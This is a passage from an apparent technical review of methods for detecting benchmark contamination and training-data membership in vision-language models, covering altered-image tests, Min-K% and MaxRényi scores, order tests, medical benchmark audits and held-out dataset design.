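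The comparison with the clean model is more informative. The clean model scored 6.4 points higher on the altered questions, a difference of nearly two standard errors even without pairing the answers. But this comparison gives up the test's main advantage, which is that it doesn't require a clean model.

This run also showed no inflation, unlike Song and colleagues' ScienceQA runs, in which leaked test questions clearly raised accuracy. The benchmarks may explain the difference. ScienceQA's questions come from school materials and may resemble one another, so learning from one can help a model answer others. RealWorldQA's scenes may have less in common.

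A cut-off of zero is just as unreliable for clean models. When OpenAI's o3 model did the filtering, clean Qwen2-VL scored 74.15 on the original questions and 74.83 on the altered ones, a difference of only two answers out of 294. If it had got a few more of the altered questions wrong, the test would have wrongly flagged it as contaminated.

The paper tests too few models known to be clean to show how often false alarms occur. LLaVA-1.5 came out before both RealWorldQA and MMStar, but MMStar reuses older questions that the model may have seen. Qwen2-VL came out in the same year as the benchmarks, so the team had to assume that it was clean. They made the same assumption about GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models, all of which passed by scoring higher on the altered RealWorldQA questions than on the originals. Those passes can't confirm that the test works, because the models' training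 history is unknown.

### Questions that survive filtering

Filtering removed 325 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and about two thirds of MMStar's 1,500. The paper gives the number left in MMStar as both 478 and 495, and the reported percentages fit 495.

Park and colleagues argue that the questions left after filtering are representative because clean models score about the same on them as on the full benchmarks. Qwen2-VL scored 70.45 on the filtered RealWorldQA questions and 70.33 on all of them. But LLaVA scored 37.78 on the filtered MMStar questions and 32.87 on all of them, so the filtered set seems somewhat easier for it.

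Question sets with similar scores can also contain different types of question. The image generator struggles with text and complex geometry, so questions about them are probably more likely to be left out. The test could therefore miss contamination limited to charts, documents or geometry diagrams.

When o3 replaced the human checkers, it kept 294 RealWorldQA questions, 253 of which the humans had also kept. The team calls this high agreement, but o3 rejected 187 questions that the humans had kept, and the two filters made the same decision on about 70% of the questions. The test still flagged all the contaminated models with o3's selection, so its results don't depend on one exact set of questions.

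The method also needs questions that can't be answered without the image. If the wording alone determines the answer, a new image can't make a different option correct. This rules out many older benchmarks, including much of ScienceQA, but not MMStar or RealWorldQA, whose makers chose questions that depend on the image.

Contamination is harder to detect when answers are open-ended. Park and colleagues had models describe pictures from CounterCurate, which pairs generated images that differ in a few details, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each description fitted the right picture. The test missed three of 12 contaminated models, all of which had undergone one pass of standard fine-tuning. Contamination had also raised these three models' scores on the altered pictures, from about 77% to between 88% and 89%, probably because they had learned what kind of description was wanted. A test that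 looks for falling scores can miss contamination when what a model learns from the test items also helps it with new pictures.

### Newer detectors

Some newer methods keep the question and change the text around it. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) add other examples from the same dataset to a text-only model's prompt. The examples usually raise the model's confidence on a dataset it hasn't trained on, because they show the style of the answers, but may lower it on one it has trained on. The method tests whole datasets, so a positive result may reflect exposure to the training split as well as leaked test items.

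Another approach is a quiz in which the model must pick the original question from among reworded versions. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used this Data Contamination Quiz on the text of its new medical benchmark and found negligible contamination in the models it tested. The paper advises caution about these estimates because the quiz normally names the dataset in its prompt, which could help a model recall the original, and a new benchmark has no familiar name. The quiz also can't show whether a model was trained on the images.

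*FiMMIA* (2026) goes further and trains a neural network to recognise exposed items from how a multimodal model behaves on altered inputs.

Later training can hide the evidence these detectors rely on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that, in text-only reasoning models, reinforcement learning concealed signs of earlier contamination from supervised fine-tuning. Passing a detection test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated if the model has had such training.

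Contamination detectors can also give false alarms. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu (2026) applied four detectors to medical models and to BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that couldn't have had the same exposure to medical questions. Two of the detectors gave the same apparent signs of contamination for BLIP-2 as for the medical models. Xu concluded that neither is reliable on its own for small groups of medical models, and that researchers should compare their results with those for a model from before the medical training.

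## Statistical tests for whether an item was in the training data

Membership inference uses a model's outputs to estimate whether a given question or picture was in its training data, whereas tests with altered questions look for a fall in accuracy across a benchmark. Much of this research comes from the study of privacy, where the item might be someone's medical scan, so papers often call such a test an "attack". They call items in the training data members and all other items non-members.

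### Scores and thresholds

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so the model should assign that text a higher probability than similar new text. The simplest score is the average log-probability of an item's tokens. The tester chooses a threshold and labels every item that scores above it a member of the training data.

Common phrases also get high probabilities, whether or not the model trained on that particular text. Min-K%, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), therefore averages only the least probable tokens, usually the lowest 20%. The idea is that an unfamiliar text will probably contain at least a few surprising words. Min-K%++ also takes into account how the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the score for each token as

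z = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability of the token that actually came next, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The item's score is the average of its lowest K% of z values.

Suppose the actual token had a probability of 10%. If the model gave the other 90% to a single different token, z is −3. If it spread the 90% evenly over 90 tokens, z is +3. The plain log-probability is the same in both cases, but in the second the actual token was the model's top prediction.

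At a given threshold, a test's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Papers usually report the true positive rate at the threshold where the false positive rate is 5%, along with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

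### VL-MIA and the image-corruption method

*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu et al., 2024) introduced VL-MIA, the first benchmark for such tests on large multimodal models. One part, VL-MIA/Flickr, has 300 COCO photographs as members and 300 photographs uploaded to Flickr since January 2024 as non-members. Another part pairs web images from the models' training data with images DALL-E generated from the same captions. A text part pairs answers from the instruction data with GPT-4's answers to the same questions.

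An image enters the language model as vectors, so there are no image tokens whose probability one could look up. Li and colleagues get around this by having the model describe the picture. They then feed the picture, the instruction and the description back in and measure the model's uncertainty at each position. Their measure is the Rényi entropy

H = log(Σ pⱼ^α) / (1 − α)

where pⱼ is the probability of the j-th possible next token and α sets how much weight the likeliest tokens get. The score, MaxRényi-K%, is the average over the K% of positions with the highest entropy. A low score suggests a member, because the model should be more confident about a familiar picture. For LLaVA-1.5, the best version reached an AUC of 0.743 on the Flickr part. The team also reports 0.815 for GPT-4, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company can check those labels.

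Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, used the picture more directly. They blur it slightly and compare the vectors for the original and blurred versions, patch by patch:

s = (1/N) Σ cos(eᵢ, e′ᵢ)

Here N is the number of patches, and eᵢ and e′ᵢ are the vectors for patch i before and after blurring. A high similarity suggests that the picture was in the training data, assuming that a model trained on the original can still recognise a blurred copy. On VL-MIA/Flickr, this test gave an AUC of 0.881 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a true positive rate of 33.3% at 5% false positives. The best figures from older methods were 0.743 and 21.0%. For models that return only text, a variant compares the model's descriptions of the original and a heavily blurred copy, which gave 0.652 and 13.7%.

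One of the team's own checks casts doubt on what the method detects, because the method worked slightly better (0.885) with vectors taken straight from the image encoder, before the connector. LLaVA-1.5's developers kept that encoder frozen, so LLaVA's training can't have produced that signal. Wu and colleagues suggest that the encoder's earlier training included the photographs, but photographs from before 2014 may also react to blur differently from those of 2024. The score also depends on the kind of image, since the method failed on the DALL-E images, many of which resisted corruption better than the real pictures.

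### Telling members from non-members without the model

*FiMMIA*, a 2026 toolkit for membership inference, includes a check for this problem. It extracts simple features from each item, such as texture and frequency patterns in an image, and trains a small classifier on them to separate members from non-members, without using any output from the multimodal model. *FiMMIA* compares the classifier's AUC with the best AUC earlier papers reported for real membership tests.

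| Test set | Members | Non-members | Best reported test | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-MIA/Flickr | COCO photographs | Flickr photographs from 2024 on | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA/DALL-E | Web images | DALL-E images from the same captions | 0.840 | 0.999 |
| VL-MIA/Text, 32 words | Instruction answers | GPT-4's answers | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| VL-MIA/Text, 64 words | Instruction answers | GPT-4's answers | 0.993 | 0.955 |

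Two other teams reached the same conclusion. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) trained a small image classifier on 300 of the pictures and got 0.991 on the remaining Flickr pictures and 0.874 on the remaining DALL-E pictures. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan et al., 2025) got 0.949 and 0.729 using image embeddings.

These classifiers have no information about what a model trained on. They only learn that the members are, for example, older photographs. A membership test could succeed in the same way. If a model is more confident about the typical photograph from 2013 than about one from 2024, its confidence will separate the two groups even if it trained on neither. A high AUC on VL-MIA is therefore little evidence that a test detects training exposure, though the test may still detect it.

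Zhu and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by building test sets in which the images did not differ in membership. In one set, every image came from the training data, but the team labelled the COCO photographs "members" and the other web images "non-members". MaxRényi-K% reached an AUC of 0.848 for LLaVA-1.5 on this set, compared with 0.666 on the real Flickr part when calculated the same way. On a set with no training images, it reached 0.799.

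Research on text-only models has a similar problem. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* reported an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K%. *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that WikiMIA, a common test set, separates members from non-members by date, while MIMIR keeps the differences between them small. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports Min-K% scores of only 0.50 to 0.58 on Wikipedia text, but 0.74 to 0.83 on GitHub code.

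### Results on matched images

To measure how well the tests work, Miyamoto and colleagues trained a LLaVA-style model entirely on public data and recorded which images went into each stage. For each of three stages, they picked 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from similar sources and periods. Ten scores, including versions of Min-K% and MaxRényi-K%, had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527. At a 5% false positive rate, the highest true positive rate was 7.8%.

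The matching isn't perfect. With 1,000 images in each group, chance should rarely move an AUC more than about 0.03 from 0.5, so the 0.407 from the connector-training stage is too low to be luck. A classifier using only the images scores 0.583 for that stage. The two groups probably still differ slightly, in a way that makes the non-members look more familiar. The team also excluded training images from the non-members by looking for identical files, which would miss resized copies. The ten scores don't include the image-corruption method, so these results don't show whether it works on matched images.

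Zhu and colleagues got similar results using random splits of the training data from four open model families. Existing tests did only slightly better than guessing. They point out that these models train on huge amounts of data, usually once, and so memorise little of any one image. Developers also often rewrite the captions, so a tester doesn't know which text the model trained on. The team identifies three situations in which such tests become feasible: the model went through several passes of fine-tuning, the tester has the exact training text, or the tester can combine evidence from a set of items.

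FiMMIA's own test was designed for the first of these. It rewords each question 24 times and records how much the model's loss changes. A neural network then learns to distinguish a model's behaviour before LoRA fine-tuning on the data from its behaviour afterwards. On image tasks, the test's average AUC was 0.887. The AUC ranged from 0.962 to 0.997 when the network was trained and tested on the same model, but fell as low as 0.658 when it was trained and tested on different model families.

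These figures come from comparing two versions of a model on the same items, so differences between old and new photographs can't inflate them. However, fine-tuning could change how a model reacts to any similar question, including ones it never trained on. On English benchmarks, the detector flagged 21% of the ScienceQA test questions for LLaVA-1.5, whose published training list doesn't include ScienceQA. Under the paper's rule that a dataset is leaked if the detector flags over 10% of it, the detector agrees with Song and colleagues' option and caption tests in only 7 of 12 cases, although the paper describes the English results as almost entirely in agreement with those tests.

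*DistractMIA* (2026) proposes a test that needs only the model's written answers. The test first tunes its settings on a small reference set from a public source such as COCO. Zhu and colleagues warn that a threshold set on one kind of image can produce many errors on another, so the choice of reference images could matter as much as the method.

### Why most flagged items can be clean

As with searches for copied images, most flags can be false when few items are exposed. Suppose that a benchmark has 2,000 items and a model trained on 5% of them. A test with 60% true positives and 5% false positives flags 60 of the 100 exposed items and 95 of the 1,900 clean ones. Only 39% of the flagged items are exposed. In general, if c is the exposed share, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

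cT / (cT + (1 − c)F)

The table applies the formula to the published true positive rates, with the same 2,000 items.

| Test | True positive rate | Exposed items flagged | Clean items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60% | 60 | 95 | 39% |
| Image corruption, on VL-MIA/Flickr | 33.3% | 33 | 95 | 26% |
| Best score on matched images | 7.8% | 8 | 95 | 8% |

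Picking items at random would be right 5% of the time, so the best score on matched images barely improves on chance. For nine in ten flags to be right in the first example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.35%. Removing flagged items from a benchmark would therefore remove mostly clean ones, and probably the easier ones, since models also assign high confidence to easy questions.

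### Evidence about a whole dataset

The same test can also be used to estimate c, the share of the benchmark that the model trained on. The expected share of flagged items is F + c(T − F), which is 7.75% in the first example. A tester who knows T and F can solve for c and recover the 5%, without knowing which items the model trained on. But the estimate is very sensitive to F. If F were actually 8% on this benchmark, a tester using the original value would estimate that 5.5% of a completely clean benchmark was exposed.

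Averaging scores over many items also strengthens a weak signal. If member and non-member scores are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.55 means that the average member scores only 0.18 standard deviations above the average non-member, which is nearly useless for judging one item. With 1,000 items in each group, however, the difference between the averages is about four standard errors. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that recent studies have turned to dataset-level inference for this reason.

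Pooling items amplifies any other difference between the groups as much as it amplifies the effect of exposure. If a benchmark's questions are slightly easier than the comparison questions, and enough of them are pooled, the benchmark will appear to have been in the training data. The best comparison is with unpublished items that the same people wrote in the same way. Otherwise, a positive result may reflect only exposure to the benchmark's training split.

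### Testing the order of the questions

An order test needs no comparison items. The published file of a benchmark lists its questions in a particular order. If a language model trained on that file, it may have learned which question follows which, and so give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. They join the examples into one long text, calculate its probability under the model, and repeat this for m random shuffles. Then

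p-value = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + m)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To reach much smaller values with little compute, the team also cuts the file into blocks, shuffles within each block, and tests whether, across all the blocks, the published order is more probable than the average shuffle.

To try out the test, Oren and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. They inserted each set between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set with at least ten copies and sometimes one with only two. They found little evidence of widespread contamination when they applied the test to four public language models.

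A test based on the order of a dataset's examples controls the rate of false alarms only if every order was equally likely before anyone trained a model. A file that groups questions by picture or topic violates this condition, because any good language model will assign higher probability to an order that keeps related questions together. Benchmark makers can prevent the problem by shuffling the file once before release. The test also can't detect training on the questions in a different order. Developers commonly shuffle instruction data, so the test is better suited to detecting files that a web crawl copied whole than to detecting deliberate fine-tuning.

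### An audit of medical benchmarks

The 2026 audit by Xu and two co-authors applied an order test and Min-K%++ to multimodal models. It covered four open models and three public benchmarks of questions about medical images: SLAKE-En (1,061 test questions), PathVQA (6,719) and VQA-RAD (451). One of the models, CheXagent, specialises in chest X-rays, and the others are general. For comparison, the team added BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have no documented training on medical questions. These are the p-values from the order test:

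| Model | SLAKE-En | PathVQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | **0.0005** | 0.990 | 0.585 |
| CheXagent-8b | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.443 | **0.002** | 0.120 |
| BLIP-2 (comparison) | 0.31 | 0.0016 | Not significant |
| InstructBLIP (comparison) | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 |

Two of the 12 audited model-benchmark pairs are significant at p < 0.01, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result in every eight audits of this size. The team attributed the PathVQA result to the order in which the dataset was released, because BLIP-2 had almost the same p-value and PathVQA seems to group its questions by source slide. The other PathVQA p-values support this explanation. Two of them round to 1.000, which should be about as rare as a p-value below 0.0005. The dataset's order evidently shifts the p-values of several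 models, some up and some down.

The remaining result, Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En, is still significant at the 5% level after correction for all 27 tests in the study. Neither comparison model shows the effect. When the team sorted the questions by a scrambled version of their identifiers, the signal disappeared (p = 0.68). This check does little to identify the cause, because reordering would remove the signal whether it came from memorised order or from grouped questions.

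All these p-values are in doubt for a more basic reason. Xu's team writes that anyone can recalculate them from one saved score per question, without running a model again. But in Oren and colleagues' test, the model has to process every shuffled version, because a question's probability depends on the questions before it. A calculation that uses only saved scores can detect runs of easy or hard questions in a file, but not whether a model learned their order. Xu's team also describes the scoring as order-sensitive, like the original, which is hard to reconcile with using only saved scores. Until someone reruns the test with full shuffled texts, the SLAKE-En result is little more than a reason to look further.

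The same caution applies to an extra test on 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a larger medical benchmark. All four models, and a fifth called MedGemma, had p-values below 0.003. The team considers this its strongest evidence of leakage because BLIP-2 showed no sign of it. But BLIP-2's p-value was 1.000, which again suggests that the order of questions in the file affects even a model without medical training.

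### Why the Min-K%++ signal failed

For each question, the team subtracted the other models' median Min-K%++ score from the tested model's score. It flagged a model if this difference was above 100 on more than 5% of questions. On SLAKE-En, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision each had a difference above 100 on about 24% of questions, and the same 25 questions scored highest for both. In an earlier draft, the team took this as a sign that the two models had trained on the same leaked data.

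Then it added BLIP-2, which exceeded 100 on 19.8% of the questions and had the same top 25. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision were now at 19.2% and 19.6%, and shared medical training couldn't explain these results.

The choice of comparison models caused this. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had very low scores on many SLAKE-En questions. When the team tested CheXagent, it was compared with these two models and LLaVA-OneVision, so the median score on those questions was always low or nearly low. Every question that was easy for CheXagent then looked suspiciously easy. All the large differences came from closed questions with short answers, such as "yes" or the name of an organ. The team reproduced the effect in a simulation without contamination, in which a model exceeded the limit on 30.7% of questions.

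The formula for z may explain why the differences ran into the thousands. If a model assigns almost all of the probability to one answer and one in ten million to the reference answer, z is about −3,200. A one-word answer has few other tokens to bring the average closer to zero. A model could therefore get an extremely low score just because its most likely answer is worded differently from the reference.

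This is why Xu's team wants researchers to check these relative scores, and the overlap between models' top questions, against a model from outside the field. Researchers should likewise check the file for structure before attributing a significant order test to memorisation. Among the benchmarks, the team recommends VQA-RAD as the safer choice and would treat the public copy of OmniMedVQA as contaminated. It also suggests inspecting the SLAKE-En pictures that an image search matched to published medical figures, although a manual review found at most one possible duplicate among the 20 matches. VQA-RAD's clean result is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a test on 451 questions can miss an effect that one on several thousand would detect.

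## What held-out datasets can show about generalisation

Suppose a complete and accurate list of a model's training data lets us label every dataset correctly as seen or unseen, and the model averages 78% on the seen datasets and 62% on the unseen ones. Exposure to the seen datasets is only one of several possible causes of the 16-point gap, so the gap alone doesn't measure how badly the model generalises.

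### What makes up a gap

Exposure to a dataset's training split may give a model real skills, a sense of which answers are common or, if test items leaked, the test answers themselves.

The unseen datasets may also be harder. VQAv2 has better photographs than VizWiz, according to *Question Generation for Evaluating Cross-Dataset Shifts in Multi-modal Grounding* (2022). If a model trained on VQAv2 fails on VizWiz, the cause could be the photographs, the questions or both.

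A model's score on an unseen dataset also depends on its familiarity with the answer format. *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering* (2018) illustrates how two datasets can have questions about the same picture but differ in the style of question, the correct answers and the wrong options. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on another. Accuracy fell notably for every model and benchmark, and the paper concludes that the models had largely learned the benchmark rather than the task. But some of the models could only choose from a fixed list of frequent answers, so they got a question wrong whenever the right answer wasn't on the list, however well they interpreted the picture.

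The room a model has to improve on a dataset limits how much exposure to it can add. A model that would score 95% without training on the dataset can gain at most 5 points from that training, while one that would score 50% can gain up to 50. A small gap between seen and unseen datasets may therefore mean only that the seen datasets were already easy.

### Comparison with a clean model

Testing a clean model, one trained on none of these datasets, gives an estimate of how much of the gap between seen and unseen scores doesn't come from exposure. If the clean model scores 70% on the datasets the fine-tuned model has seen and 60% on those it hasn't, that estimate is 10 percentage points.

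| Model | Seen datasets | Unseen datasets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| Clean | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

effect of exposure ≈ (78 − 62) − (70 − 60) = 6 points

This subtraction is valid only if the other differences between the datasets affect both models equally, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger. For example, a clean model might score 90% on the seen datasets and 60% on the unseen ones, while a stronger model scores 95% and 80%. The stronger model makes half as many errors on both groups, so nothing suggests that exposure helped it on the seen datasets. But its gap is 15 points and the clean model's is 30, so the subtraction gives −15, as if exposure had done harm. The result is negative because the stronger model could beat the clean model by at most 10 points on the seen datasets, but by up to 40 on the unseen ones.

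Repeating the comparison with error rates is therefore useful. In the first example, the exposed model makes 27% fewer errors than the clean one on the seen datasets and 5% fewer on the unseen ones, so both methods suggest an effect of exposure. The 6-point estimate is still imprecise. If each of the four scores came from 1,000 questions, its standard error would be about 2.9 points, or less if the two models tend to get the same questions right.

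The 6 points don't measure memorisation either, since they include whatever the model legitimately learned from the training splits. They may also leave out part of the benefit of that training. If training on the seen datasets is the reason the exposed model scores 62% rather than 60% on the unseen datasets, the subtraction removes those 2 points.

### Training with and without a dataset

A stronger design is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data includes a particular dataset, then test both on that dataset. Both copies answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty between datasets don't affect the comparison.

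Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, ran a comparison of this kind while developing UniSim, a family of models that imitate human judgements of similarity. One task is to pick which of two images better fits a text. They added three datasets for this task to the training data one at a time, leaving the data for three other tasks unchanged. These are the accuracies for the larger of two CLIP models.

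| Training data for this task | HQ-Edit | HPDv2 | MagicBrush | Average of two unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 84.7 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 63.0 |
| HQ-Edit | 87.9 | 78.7 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| HQ-Edit and HPDv2 | 84.7 | 82.1 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
| All three | 86.0 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 70.4 |

Adding MagicBrush raised the score on MagicBrush by 37.5 points and left the unseen average almost unchanged, so nearly all the benefit was specific to that dataset. Adding HPDv2 raised the score on HPDv2 by only 3.4 points but raised the unseen average by 5.1. The final gap between seen and unseen scores does not show this difference on its own.

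Much of the 37.5-point rise on MagicBrush recovered accuracy that the model had lost by training on other data. The original CLIP scored 78.2, and the first round of training cut this almost to chance, which is 50% for a choice between two images. The gain over the original model was 13.6 points. The effect of adding a dataset therefore depends on what else the model trained on.

A careful version of this design replaces the missing dataset with an equal number of other examples, so that both copies get the same amount of training, and repeats each run with several random seeds. This takes a lot of compute for a large model. The design also measures only the kind of exposure that researchers create. To measure the effect of leaked test items, they have to add those items to the training data, as Song and colleagues did with ScienceQA.

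### How few datasets limit the evidence

Most researchers can't retrain the models they study, so they compare average results on seen and unseen datasets. The number of datasets then sets a limit on the evidence. In a permutation test, a researcher reassigns the labels in every possible way and counts how many assignments give a gap at least as large as the real one. With three seen and four unseen datasets, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, the number of assignments is

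7! / (3! × 4!) = 35

Even if the real labels give the largest gap of any assignment, the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. A two-sided rank-based test can't give a p-value below 2/35, or about 0.06. With five datasets of each kind, there would be 252 assignments and the minimum one-sided p-value would be 1/252, or about 0.004.

Testing more questions or more models doesn't lower this limit, because there are still only seven datasets. Zhou and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a frozen connector already reach it, because the fine-tuning methods' scores differ more on every unseen dataset than on any seen one.

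Even a low p-value wouldn't show that exposure caused the gap between seen and unseen datasets. The test assumes that the seen and unseen labels were assigned at random, but developers choose their training data. If they prefer large, popular datasets with good photographs, the two groups will differ in ways unrelated to exposure.

### What exactly is unseen

A held-out dataset may be only partly new to a model, because its images or type of task can still be familiar. The claims a held-out test can support therefore depend on what the researchers kept out of training.

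| Held out | A good score suggests that the model can handle | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | New patients at familiar hospitals | The look of each hospital's images |
| Hospitals | Images from new hospitals | The style of question and the usual answers |
| Labels | Objects that one part of the model never trained on | The same objects, to the other parts |
| Combinations | New pairings of familiar actions and objects | Pairings that occurred in pretraining |
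| Datasets | New collections for a practised task | The task and the answer format |
| Tasks | A new kind of judgement | The images and subject matter |
| Rules | A changed instruction | The rest of the task |
| Visual conditions | A changed appearance or location | The rules and the answer format |

### Patients and hospitals

Medical images show how much the choice matters. Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tissue, which hospitals scan into very large pictures called whole-slide images. Many public datasets of questions about these images draw on one repository, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). Its slide codes identify the hospital, the patient and the individual slide.

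*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses these codes to compare eight training sets with four test sets. WSI-Bench's training set includes 83.1% of the patients in its own test set, 92.3% of those in another benchmark, SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, and all of those in the test set of a third, WSI-VQA. WSI-VQA splits its data by patient, so its training and test sets have no patients in common, but every hospital in the test set is also in the training set.

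A shared hospital matters if its slides have a recognisable look, for example because of its stains or scanner. The team tested this by measuring the cosine similarity of pairs of slides with two image encoders, CONCH and TITAN.

| Pair of slides | CONCH | TITAN |
|---|---|---|
| Different hospitals | 0.664 | 0.233 |
| Same hospital, different patients | 0.847 | 0.739 |
| Same patient | 0.936 | 0.902 |

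Slides from the same hospital are much more alike than slides from different hospitals, even when they come from different patients. A hospital that contributed mostly one type of cancer would also have similar slides, so stains and scanners may not explain the whole difference. A simple classifier trained to name the hospital from the image features reached an AUC of 0.955 with CONCH and 0.980 with TITAN. This is weaker evidence because the paper doesn't say whether the classifier's training and test slides came from different patients, so it may partly have recognised patients.

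The evidence that this overlap raises scores is much weaker. The team tested one model, WSI-LLaVA, on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA and compared its accuracy on patients who were in its training data with its accuracy on patients who weren't. Accuracy was 3 to 8 points higher for the seen patients in all four subsets reported. In the largest subset, which had 325 questions about seen patients and only 58 about unseen ones, the difference was 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 6.9 points. The paper calls the four subsets independent, but one of them contains another. And without results from a model trained on none of these patients, we can't rule out that the seen patients were simply easier cases.

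The paper also argues that the highest published accuracies occur on the most contaminated benchmarks, but its table has clear exceptions. SlideChat scored 81.2% on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA with no patient overlap, while PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% with 94.3% overlap.

Some of the same researchers introduced CleanSlide in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It has 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 TCGA slides, and its training, validation and test parts share no patients or hospitals. The team also checked for duplicate questions across the parts, wording that reveals the answer, clues in the options and questions that a text-only model can answer.

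The next table gives accuracy on 13,717 test questions, chosen because three general-purpose models got them wrong by plurality vote when answering without the slide. PairSlide, the team's own model, was trained partly on pairs of slides for which the same question has opposite answers.

| Model | With the slide | With a blank image | Gain from the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlideChat, as released | 44.7% | 41.0% | 3.7 points |
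| SlideChat, trained on CleanSlide | 62.7% | 56.1% | 6.6 points |
| PairSlide | 67.4% | 57.8% | 9.6 points |

On new patients at new hospitals, the version of SlideChat trained on CleanSlide scored 18.0 points higher than the released version when given the slide, and 15.1 points higher when given a blank image. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from learning patterns in the questions and answers, which still help at new hospitals because the style of question is the same.

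The team divides the gain from the slide by the largest possible gain, to account for room to improve, then multiplies the result by accuracy. PairSlide scores 15.29 on this measure. In the abstract, the team calls this score a 15.29% gain from image evidence, but the actual gain is 9.6 points.

CleanSlide is free of contamination only for models trained on its own training split. Some of its questions come from WSI-Bench, SlideBench and WSI-VQA, and other models may have trained on slides from its test patients. The released SlideChat could therefore score higher because it saw some of these questions or slides in training.

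### Labels and combinations

In *Prompt the Unseen*, Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) held out object labels to test whether a connector can pass on information about kinds of object it never trained on. From a large set of photographs with labelled objects, they put 1,780 labels in a seen group and 1,246 in an unseen group, keeping related labels together so that the groups had little in common. They trained only the connector, using the seen labels, and tested it on new photographs with four possible labels for each object.

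With CLIP as the image encoder and a 3-billion-parameter language model, accuracy was 84.2% on seen labels and 74.2% on unseen ones. The paper reports that the connector kept 88% of its seen performance, but both accuracies include the 25 points a model would get by guessing. With those points subtracted from both, the connector kept 83%. For the smallest language model tested, the same correction lowers the reported figure from 79% to 69%.

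These results support a claim about the connector only, because the "unseen" objects had probably appeared in the training data of both the encoder and the language model. Encoders trained without text also did well, reaching 66.9% and 72.7% on unseen labels, so CLIP's training on captions can't be the whole explanation. One group of labels may also be harder than the other. Training a second connector with the two groups swapped, then averaging the two gaps between seen and unseen labels, would cancel that difference.

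A split can also keep every object and action in training and hold out only certain combinations. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues, 2024) does this with cooking videos. In its example, a model trains on videos of cutting and on videos of celery, then has to describe someone cutting celery, which it didn't see in training. Individual verbs and objects are about equally common in the training and test videos, so a low score can't be due to rare words. The team warns that the split may not hold for pretrained models, which could have seen the held-out combinations elsewhere.

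### Datasets and tasks

UniSim shows how much results can differ between withheld datasets and withheld tasks. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained on four tasks but withheld some of the datasets for those tasks. They also withheld three tasks completely: comparing attributes such as brightness, finding the odd one out among three images, and retrieving images similar to a given one. The scores are again for the larger CLIP model.

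| Test | Original CLIP | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld datasets, average of six tests | 68.7 | 75.8 |
| Withheld task: attributes | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Withheld task: odd one out | 65.8 | 53.7 |
| Withheld task: retrieval | 45.5 | 25.1 |

A paper that reported only the first row could fairly claim that the model generalises to unseen datasets, but the other rows show that the same training made it much worse at two related tasks. These losses are measured against the same model before training, so the difficulty of the tasks can't explain them.

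Answer format can explain some drops in accuracy, at least for the version built on LLaVA-NeXT-0.5B, a large multimodal model. Its accuracy at finding the odd one out fell from 33.7% to 24.2%, where random guessing would give 33.3%. The team attributes the drop to the training data, which always offered two alternatives. A score below chance suggests a bad habit more than an inability to compare images.

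### Rules and visual conditions

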